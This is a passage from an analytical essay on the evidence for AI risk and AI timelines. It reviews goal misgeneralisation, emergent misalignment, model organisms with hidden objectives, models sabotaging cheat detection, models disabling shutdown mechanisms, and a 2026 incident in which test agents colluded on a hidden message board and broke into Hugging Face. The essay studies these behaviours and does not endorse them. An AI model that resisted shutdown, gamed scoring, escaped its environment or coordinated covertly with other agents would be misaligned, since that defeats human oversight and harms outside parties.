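The result moves her somewhat in either direction. Seeing the fault has a Bayes factor of only 1.5 because 0.6 and 0.4 are close together, and doubts about external validity can explain why they are. Perhaps she sees a one in four chance that whatever governs the fault in today's models will also govern it in future ones. In that case her test is excellent, and today's models will show the fault with a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Otherwise they are as likely as not to show it, whatever future systems do. Her overall probabilities are then

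0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6 if the claim is true, and
0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4 if it is false.

If she were certain of the common cause, the same observation would have a Bayes factor of 9 and would raise her probability from 0.3 to 0.79, but if she were certain there was none, her probability would stay at 0.3. She may therefore learn more by finding out what causes the fault than by running the test again.

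Repeating the test on other models helps only if they might have given different results. Five independent observations, each with a factor of 1.5, would give a combined factor of about 7.6 and raise her probability to 0.76. But if five companies train similar networks on similar data, and any fault in one appears in all of them, then five tests provide no more evidence than one. Physicists look for Hawking's effect in different materials to avoid this problem.

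### Goal misgeneralisation

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which relied on argument and contained no experiments. They pointed out that a system could do well in training while pursuing the wrong goal, if the right goal would have led to the same behaviour there. They imagined an agent that learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, it might go to the door or to something red. Researchers now call the second outcome goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

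Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced the effect in small game-playing agents, in work first released in 2021 and published as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still handled the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It tended to go for the gem, which is almost exactly the mistake about colour that Hubinger and his colleagues had imagined.

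The researchers chose games in which training could not separate two goals, but they did not program which one the agent would learn, so this was a real experiment on running code. It also satisfied Hanson's rule, because it showed that an idea invented for advanced AI could describe a system people could examine. It gave much weaker support to the claim that future AI will have dangerous goals, because even someone who thought that claim absurd would expect a network to confuse two things that had always appeared together. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels also made the fault much less common.

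### What experts relied on in 2023

For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptical about it. Several said that experiments on present systems made up only a small part of their reasons for concern. One guessed that conceptual arguments accounted for 60% of those reasons and examples for 40%, but admitted to "pulling this out of the air a little bit". Another agreed that details of what current systems could do were not very important to their view.

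Hadshar thought the evidence was strong for specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally but misses their purpose. One public list had more than 70 examples. An OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game earned points by driving in circles and crashing instead of finishing the race. A healthcare program trained to predict patients' costs rated Black patients as less ill than they were, because hospitals had spent less on them. The evidence for goal misgeneralisation was weaker, because the examples were few, harmless and open to other interpretations. Hadshar found no public example of an AI system with bad goals seeking power.

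One interviewee found this gap unsurprising, because no system could yet reason at a very abstract level and so none had made a mistake about its goals at that level. If so, the good behaviour of 2023 models was not reassuring, but no experiment on them could have supported the worry either. A year earlier, Ajeya Cotra could similarly think of few experiments that would change her mind. Another interviewee said the best objection he had heard from intelligent people was that the evidence was of a weaker kind than governments normally use to justify expensive policies. Anyone who accepted it, they argued, would also have to believe many other people with alarming theories.

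### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published a result that few people had expected. They took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions chosen for the purpose, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to people or otherwise malicious. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

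In the control experiments, a model trained in the same way on secure code showed no such change, and neither did a model trained on the insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for a computer security class. So the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause the change, which seemed to depend on the assistant in the examples behaving as if it meant to harm an unsuspecting user.

Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising each result on a list would be, with the real results mixed in among other possible ones. The researchers rated the real ones highly surprising. Yudkowsky also wrote that he would not have predicted the outcome. This counts in favour of the critics, because running code revealed something important about trained systems that years of argument had not.

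The implications for future systems are less clear. The obvious reading is that a small mistake in a narrow part of training can damage a model's general conduct. Yudkowsky thought the result might be the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that a model's good qualities are linked, in which case training that strengthens one may strengthen the rest. Since the result fits both readings, it is hardly any evidence that advanced AI will turn out badly, though it is strong evidence that narrow training can have broad effects.

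Other researchers soon reproduced the effect. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in three families of models, including a model with only half a billion parameters. A team at OpenAI found the effect in its own models and traced much of it to a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect. When *Nature* published the original study in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1, a more capable model than GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers about half the time.

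These replications make it very unlikely that the first result was a quirk of one model or one set of examples. They also provide a partial account of the mechanism and a sign that the effect does not fade as models improve, which is the kind of information external validity depends on. But all the models were language models that had learned from similar text, so the replications are far from independent tests of what another kind of AI would do.

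### Model organisms

A model organism is an AI system that researchers deliberately give a suspected fault in order to study it, much as biologists breed mice with a human disease. Because they know the fault, they can check whether a detection method finds it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not.

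A planted fault may not resemble one that arises by itself, which is again a question of external validity. Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, is a collection of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. How easily an investigator could find the behaviour depended heavily on the training method the researchers had used to plant it, so a detection method that works on model organisms may fail on a fault with a different origin.

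Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to natural conditions in November 2025. They gave a model information about ways of cheating on programming tasks, then trained it on the kind of tasks Anthropic actually used, some of which allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as intended, and at the same point in training began to misbehave in ways they had not trained. In one test, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage code for detecting cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear.

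The most careful criticism of this kind of research is *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. They compared work on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, read human motives into the behaviour, and worked without proper controls or a clear theory. McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976 about programmers who called a routine UNDERSTAND.

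Experiments on shutdown lend the complaint some support. Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave language models simple mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. It reported in 2025 that several leading models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, in one condition as often as 97% of the time, and that some did so despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Much of this behaviour was probably a muddled attempt to follow orders, though it resembled the self-preservation that theorists had predicted. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind pointed out that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown. When they stated that permitting the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Such confusion could still be dangerous in a more powerful system, but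 it would need a different remedy from self-preservation.

Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about missing controls applies less to the emergent misalignment experiments, which compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code and with models trained on insecure code requested for a security class. Good behaviour in an experiment can be just as misleading as bad behaviour, because a model may act differently when it detects a test than when it treats the situation as real.

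### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most striking observation of 2026 came from an unplanned event. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company worked out only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them.

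METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, more than to steal the answers.

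The number of agents makes the incident more serious but adds little to the statistical evidence. The agents communicated with one another, so the attack is better treated as one event with many participants than as 700 separate trials. It is still strong evidence against the belief that capable agents will stay inside a test environment unless told to leave. The usual objection that the victim and the damage were imaginary does not apply. The attack is much weaker evidence that AI systems will try to take power from people, because the agents had been given a hacking task and appeared to be pursuing a higher score.

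### Whether anyone has shown the code

Researchers and companies have met some of the demands of the LessWrong commenter who wrote "Show me the code". The systems they tested have real architectures and solve a wide range of problems. In July 2026, some of these systems left their environment without being asked and harmed an outside company. Several groups have reproduced emergent misalignment.

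He could fairly reject some of this evidence. He had dismissed exploiting a badly written reward as a bug that engineers can handle, and agents that attack a company to learn about their scoring are doing something similar. But OpenAI did not identify its own agents until a week after the attack had ended. No experiment or incident described here shows an AI system using force against its makers when it could have asked them what they meant, or defending its own existence at any cost. The evidence so far makes the challenge much harder to use as a dismissal, but does not meet it on the point he cared about most.

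No one has a complete technical reason to expect emergent misalignment in larger systems as well. Work on internal patterns partly explains how it happens in present language models, but doesn't show what would happen in a system that works differently. Some people who fear advanced AI think that difference will be decisive. In a LessWrong discussion in late 2023, one of them argued that language models lack the general problem-solving ability that would make an AI dangerous, so their behaviour reveals almost nothing about a machine that has it.

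He did say what would count against his view. An AI writing a piece of software would have to run into an unsolved mathematical problem, recognise it, develop new theory to solve it and then finish the software, all without a person directing the work. AI systems would also have to do this regularly and in most fields, since an isolated success might be a fluke. If the systems of 2026 or their successors reach that standard, experiments on them will bear on general AI even by his account. Until then, his view implies that chatbots' behaviour, good or bad, is not evidence of how dangerous general AI will be.

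Nate Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that people will have to rely, for at least some parts of a system's design, on a theory that works on the first high-stakes attempt. Experiments on weaker systems can reduce that reliance, especially if they reveal why a fault occurs. They can't eliminate it, because some system will be the first that can do serious harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, so running the code is not always the cautious choice that the critics assumed it to be.

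## Testing forecasts of when transformative AI arrives and how fast it grows

The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents is evidence of how some AI systems behaved in July 2026, but it is much weaker evidence of when AI will transform the economy or how fast AI will improve once it can do AI research.

Forecasters describe three quite different things as evidence on these questions: measured trends, controlled experiments and simulations. To find out whether AI tools speed up programmers, a company could compare its programmers' output before and after they got the tools. This would measure a trend, but the programmers might have become faster anyway. In a controlled experiment, the company would toss a coin before each task to decide whether the programmer may use AI, and then compare the times. A simulation would only work out what follows from an analyst's assumptions about the tools, so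 it would contain no evidence about programmers.

### AI 2027's simulation

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at almost every intellectual task. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The group also published forecasts to support the story, and the code for some of them.

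Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer. The simpler of their two methods gave both forecasters a median of 2027.

That method extends a trend in "time horizons", a measure developed by METR. An AI system with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. This was roughly the best any system could do in March 2025. Jurkovic guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 250 working hours, which is ten doublings from 15 minutes. Lifland guessed that it would need a horizon of ten years. Both put the current doubling time at about 4.5 months. They gave a 40% to 45% probability that progress would accelerate,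 with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

With a constant doubling time, ten doublings take 45 months. On the accelerating curve, *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

Ten doublings take about 29 months, and the total stays under 45 months however many more follow. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028.

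The blogger and computational physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this happens wherever the curve starts. If the best AI of 2025 could do only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, it would need about 46 doublings to reach Jurkovic's threshold. These would take 17 years at a constant rate, but just under 45 months on the accelerating curve. A reader who put 15 nanoseconds into the published simulation found that the most likely date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

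On this curve, the 4.5 months and the 10% therefore determine the latest possible date, however little AI can do at the start. Lifland and Jurkovic had guessed the 10% and, in the first version, gave it no margin of uncertainty. They had some reason to expect acceleration, since METR's trend had recently become steeper and a two-month task may need few skills beyond those needed for a one-month task. titotal replied that a few recent data points could equally well reflect a temporary bump or a new constant rate.

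The simulation also sped up progress on every curve to allow for AI helping with AI research. titotal ran this part backwards and found that it implied progress in 2025 was more than 50% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by only 3% to 30%. Lifland and Jurkovic later found a bug in the same part of the code. In their example, AI halfway to a superhuman coder should have sped up progress by a factor of 1.87, but the code used 3.06. Correcting this made the median forecast about nine months later.

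Their preferred method started with RE-Bench, a set of tasks in AI research engineering. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which suggested that AI would reach a score of 1.5, about the level of the best human, in 2026. But the simulation used a range of dates that each forecaster entered himself, not the result from the curve. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The report listed these ranges, but titotal thought most readers would assume they came from the curve. Fitting the curve also meant guessing the highest score AI could ever reach. They chose about 2.0, but with a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached 1.5.

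To show how little METR's eleven data points ruled out, titotal drew six curves that each fit them, if one accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. On one curve, a superhuman coder arrives within a year or so, while on another, which levels off, it never arrives. METR's own steady trend gives 2031 or 2035, depending on whether Jurkovic or Lifland is right about the threshold.

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but maintained that their main conclusions survived. They said that publishing even a flawed model lets other people see where the estimates come from. This is a good defence of publishing the code, because titotal could not have run a vague paragraph of reasoning backwards. Publishing the code also lets readers substitute their own assumptions. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, mentions that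 its writer had already set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero. But the simulation is not evidence for the 10%, or for any other number the forecasters put into it. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a note saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

A forecaster can also test a scenario by waiting to see what happens. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's figures for 2025 with actual outcomes and estimates that progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

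The results varied widely. The group had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark with the faulty tests, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-year, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the forecast of $18 billion. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the simulation that led to a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the group had published, which contained an error.

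Even the overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged over categories to keep these from dominating. A plain average over all 15 gives 75%.

This grading tests the predictions, because they could have failed and some did. But it is a weak test of whether AI progress will become explosive. Someone who expected steady improvement could have made similar predictions for 2025, so the Bayes factor for an explosion is close to 1.

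The group's later forecasts moved in both directions. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because the group now expected AI to give less help to AI research along the way. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change came partly from new measurements of time horizons and partly from Kokotajlo's own judgment, since a new model had impressed him and he reduced his guess of the horizon necessary from three years to one.

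### Whether software could feed its own growth

The ending of *AI 2027* depends on a software intelligence explosion, in which better AI software speeds up AI research without matching growth in hardware. This is a version of the runaway self-improvement that Kruel questioned in 2012.

The following year, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to recast the dispute as a question that evidence could help answer. He asked how much each improvement in an AI would help it improve itself further. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to *k* further neutrons. With *k* at 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. For an AI, *k* would be the further improvement that each unit of improvement leads to. If *k* is 0.5, one initial unit leads to a total of only two. If *k* is 0.9 the total is ten, and if *k* is 1 or above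 there is no limit.

Yudkowsky gave an argument for each possibility. *k* could be well below 1, because many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each further step. It could be just above 1, because people have long reinvested their discoveries and the world economy has grown roughly exponentially. Or it could be far above 1, because evolution didn't need longer and longer to produce cleverer hominids, and people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in better brains. He argued for a fast explosion himself, but he wanted everyone in the dispute to write down the curve of returns they expected, so that historical evidence could rule some curves out. He thought that probably no one could work out the date of an explosion.

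*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. Even if AI's intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to increase a thousandfold, so they usually assume faster-than-exponential growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. World population followed a similar curve for part of the twentieth century, and a 1960 paper extended that curve to an infinite population in 2026, but population growth slowed.

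Thorstad expects AI research to slow down too, because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining that rate took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

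These examples are good evidence against assuming that rapid growth will continue by itself, but they don't rule out explosive growth. Chip companies had to hire extra researchers, whereas AI software that could do research would add to the research effort as it improved. Whether progress accelerated would depend on whether that effort grew faster than the problems got harder.

### The returns to research

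In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill tried to measure this. They defined software quality by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard, so if next year's methods need only a third of the power, quality has tripled. When research effort doubles, software quality rises by a factor of 2^*r*, where *r* is the returns to research.

The threshold is *r* = 1. This example assumes that AI systems do all the research and that doubling software quality doubles the amount of research they can do. With *r* at 1.2, doubling research effort makes the software 2.3 times as good. That provides 2.3 times the original effort, which makes the software 2.7 times as good, and so on without limit. With *r* at 0.8, the same doubling makes the software 1.7 times as good, and the later factors are 1.6 and 1.4, so AI still helps but the feedback fades.

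Ho and Whitfill first used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning. Their central estimates of *r* were above 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty was so large that *r* could easily have been below 1. They then made a separate estimate from OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

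The 1.1 is the yearly growth in software quality, the 1.3 is the growth in spending on computing power, and the 0.85 is the growth in staff. These are continuous growth rates, equivalent to multiplying by about 3.0, 3.7 and 2.3 each year. The weights are a guess at how the research budget is split between computing power and staff.

During that time, OpenAI was gaining computing power as well as researchers. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow quickly while the supply of chips grew slowly. In the simplest formula that allows for this, only the researchers' share of the growth counts, so *r* falls from 0.96 to about a third of that, or 0.32. The same correction brings all the estimates from published papers below 1.

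The result is not very sensitive to the budget shares. Ho and Whitfill thought computing power might take from 59% to 75% of the budget, which gives a corrected *r* between about 0.40 and 0.23. To bring *r* back to 1, software quality would have had to improve about thirtyfold each year instead of threefold.

The choice of formula matters far more, because it determines how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula with a parameter ρ. The lower ρ is, the less well thinking substitutes for experiments. If ρ is −0.2 and thinking and experiments have equal weight, even an unlimited supply of arbitrarily capable AI researchers could speed up progress by a factor of at most 2^(1/0.2), or 32. If ρ is −1, the limit is 2. Even a temporary thirtyfold speed-up would transform the world, so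 the milder bottleneck would not be very reassuring. The essay quotes Epoch AI researchers as saying they know of no good estimate of ρ.

In 2025, Whitfill and another researcher tried to estimate how well computing power and researchers can substitute for each other. The two looked like substitutes when the estimate ignored the possibility that some discoveries require experiments as large as the biggest training runs, but each looked nearly useless without the other when the estimate allowed for it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) supports the second result, reporting that the improvements in algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check.

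Ho and Whitfill also thought the data were poor. Measuring one company's staff and spending misses the ideas it took from universities, and counting the papers in one field misses ideas from other fields. Including universities would probably raise *r*, because their research has grown more slowly. For software quality they had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume it was constant. Their model was originally meant for whole economies that grow by a few percent a year, and it sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. It also treats better AI as more researchers, although a million copies of a weak model may not replace one good scientist.

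### Experiments that might improve the estimate

Ho and Whitfill concluded that statistics on existing data had yielded most of what they could, and that experiments would now be more useful. They proposed three:

- Researchers could train models with different combinations of old and new algorithms and data, to find out how much of the recent progress came from better data. If most of it did, an explosion would be less likely, unless AI can also improve the data.
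- A company could assign computing budgets to its researchers at random and see how much each group discovered. This would measure directly how far a shortage of computing power holds research back.
- Researchers could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make discoveries cheaply.

These would be real experiments on running code, but Ho and Whitfill doubted that the results would settle the question. Testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model, which only a few companies can afford. The results would also have to go into a growth model that might be wrong.

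One commenter liked the idea of doing science instead of relying on abstract arguments, but suspected that ordinary machine-learning research already covered most of the proposed data. The commenter would rather study the tasks that AI has to take over before an explosion can start, and what stands in the way, such as how many examples AI needs to learn a skill and whether it can keep learning while it works. This would be a better way to find out whether an explosion can start, while the random computing budgets would be more useful for finding out whether it would continue.

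### METR's trial of AI coding tools

One controlled experiment has already measured part of the loop. In the first half of 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large, established open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks from these projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

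The trial measured how early-2025 tools affected programmers who already knew their code very well, so it is weak evidence about later tools or other programmers. Its most durable result may be that the programmers were wrong about the direction of the effect even after doing the work. Surveys that ask people how much AI helps them therefore deserve less trust.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but the uncertainty ranges of both estimates included a small slowdown. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because some programmers had refused to take part rather than work without AI, and others had held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. METR decided to change the design because the tools had become so popular that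 a fair comparison was difficult to run.

### Time horizons when the model cheats

Many forecasters rely on the measured trend in METR's time horizons. METR estimates a model's horizon by giving it many tasks, recording how long skilled people take on each, and finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (or 80% of the time, in the version Lifland and Jurkovic used). The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and about every three and a half months from 2024 onward within that period.

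In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is about 4.6 doublings above the lower one. If horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated that spring, the choice of scoring rule shifts the estimate by about a year and a half of progress.

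Running the code did not settle which figure to use. If someone wants to know whether the model can do a company's work, cheating is a failure, because the company doesn't get the work it asked for. But a model that cheats may still be able to do the task honestly, so scoring the cheat as a failure could understate the model's ability.

The *AI 2027* team has also become less satisfied with time horizons as a measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be. Since August they have also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers. They prefer the speed-up because it is closer to what they want to predict, but METR's first trial showed that it is difficult to measure.

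### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies publish their own estimates of this speed-up. The AI Futures Project reports that when Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. Research as a whole would speed up less. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, doubling its speed makes the whole job only a third faster, and waiting for experiments to finish may reduce the gain further.

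In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues checked the quality of such research from outside the companies. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This shows that an agent can write and run all the code for a study without producing good research, though two cases are too few to establish a failure rate.

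Later in the year, METR examined Anthropic from the inside, and its report is the most important evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read their own expectations into the data.

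METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. But METR measured a trend and had no comparison group of Anthropic researchers working without AI, so the 80% is a judgement about causes. Growth in staff or computing power could account for more of the acceleration than METR thought.

People outside Anthropic also cannot check the whole argument. The acceleration is clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic has not released, and Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. Those bottlenecks account for the difference between Ho and Whitfill's figures of 0.96 and 0.32. Progress at a company that keeps adding chips is not evidence of what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

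The report changed the minds of several forecasters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect that a system able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected such a system soonest among them, had given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the predicted date a long way. The accelerating curve in *AI 2027* was also sensitive to such changes.

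### What forecasters' track records add

Another way to judge a forecast is to check how well similar forecasts have done. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues examined five famous claims about AI in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). One was the claim, in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth College conference that founded the field, that ten scientists could make significant progress on problems such as language and self-improvement in one summer. Another was a set of predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999. Volunteers rated about 42% of these as true or mostly true, whereas Kurzweil had given himself 86%. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that experts had been overconfident and that their judgement about when AI would arrive was unreliable.

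This poor record counts as much against confident forecasts that transformative AI is far away as against forecasts that it is imminent. It is a reason to widen the range of dates, which can make an early date more likely as well as a late one.

In 2023 the LessWrong writer 1a3orn searched about 700 pages of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky for claims that later events could test. 1a3orn judged that Hanson had probably done a little better, though the result depended on how much weight each topic got. 1a3orn thought this supported Hanson's rule of relying on ideas that have already predicted something. Clear predictions were very hard to find. Both men had spent most of their effort on what would happen at the end, and very little of that could be checked.

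A numerical forecast is easier to check. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used trends in spending, computer prices and algorithms to estimate when transformative AI would be affordable. A retrospective quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that she was close on spending and prices but had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they actually improved by about 200% a year. Over five years, a 30% rate multiplies efficiency by less than 4, and a 200% rate multiplies it by 243. Cotra had taken her figure mainly from one study of an old image-recognition task and had called it her least certain input. Because she had given each assumption separately, readers could find the one that failed and correct it.

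Kokotajlo has one of the better records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting most of the next five years right in a 2021 essay, though he expected AI to master the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and it did so in 2022. This record is a reason to take his later forecasts more seriously than a stranger's. But for every forecaster who was right, there may be several who were wrong and whose essays have been forgotten. His 2021 essay also described a few years of steady progress, so he did not have to predict when an intelligence explosion would begin.

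Recent forecasts of AI progress have been both too high and too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that survey respondents had overestimated benchmark scores for 2025 but underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts, reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

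An accurate forecast of benchmark scores may still be a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI observes that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree by years about when AI will match human abilities, because one thinks the benchmarks leave out most of what matters. Their score forecasts will be equally accurate, so the scores can't show who is right. That will become clear only when AI does, or fails to do, the work the benchmarks were supposed to represent.

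## What evidence suits claims about the ethics of future machines

People can check a forecast by waiting. If someone predicts that AI will do most of a laboratory's work by 2030, everyone will know in 2030 whether she was right. Waiting may not settle a claim about the ethics of a future machine, partly because people often make several such claims at once. A company that calls its planned hospital robot "ethical" could mean any of four things:

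- **Judgement:** the robot will be able to judge moral cases, such as whether to tell a frightened patient about a bad diagnosis.
- **Action:** the robot will act on its judgements.
- **Stability:** the robot's values will stay the same as it becomes more capable.
- **Rightness:** the robot's values are the right ones.

The company can test judgement by giving the robot unfamiliar cases and comparing its answers and reasons with those of thoughtful people. Good answers don't show how the robot will act, so the company also has to watch what it does, especially when acting well requires a sacrifice or when it has no sign that anyone is watching. To test stability, the company can give each new version the same questions and situations. A change in the responses would count against the claim. Consistent responses would give it only limited support, because the next version may have abilities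 that none of the tested ones had.

None of these tests shows whether the values are right. Suppose a careful trial finds that patients suffer less when the robot lies to them about a fatal illness. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters will count this in the robot's favour, while someone who thinks patients have a right to the truth will not. They agree about the trial, so repeating it can't end their disagreement. The result still matters, because if the lies had increased suffering, both would have objected to them. But an experiment can support a moral conclusion only when combined with a moral premise, which people have to defend in some other way.

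### The smiling-face dispute

One long dispute involves all four claims. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving machines a love of all humans instead of laws to obey, because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine might look for loopholes. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build that ability permanently into more intelligent machines. Human happiness would then reinforce whatever behaviour had caused it.

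Yudkowsky objected that the learned detector might also accept a tiny picture of a smiling face, and that a machine powerful enough to rearrange matter might then fill the galaxy with molecular smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

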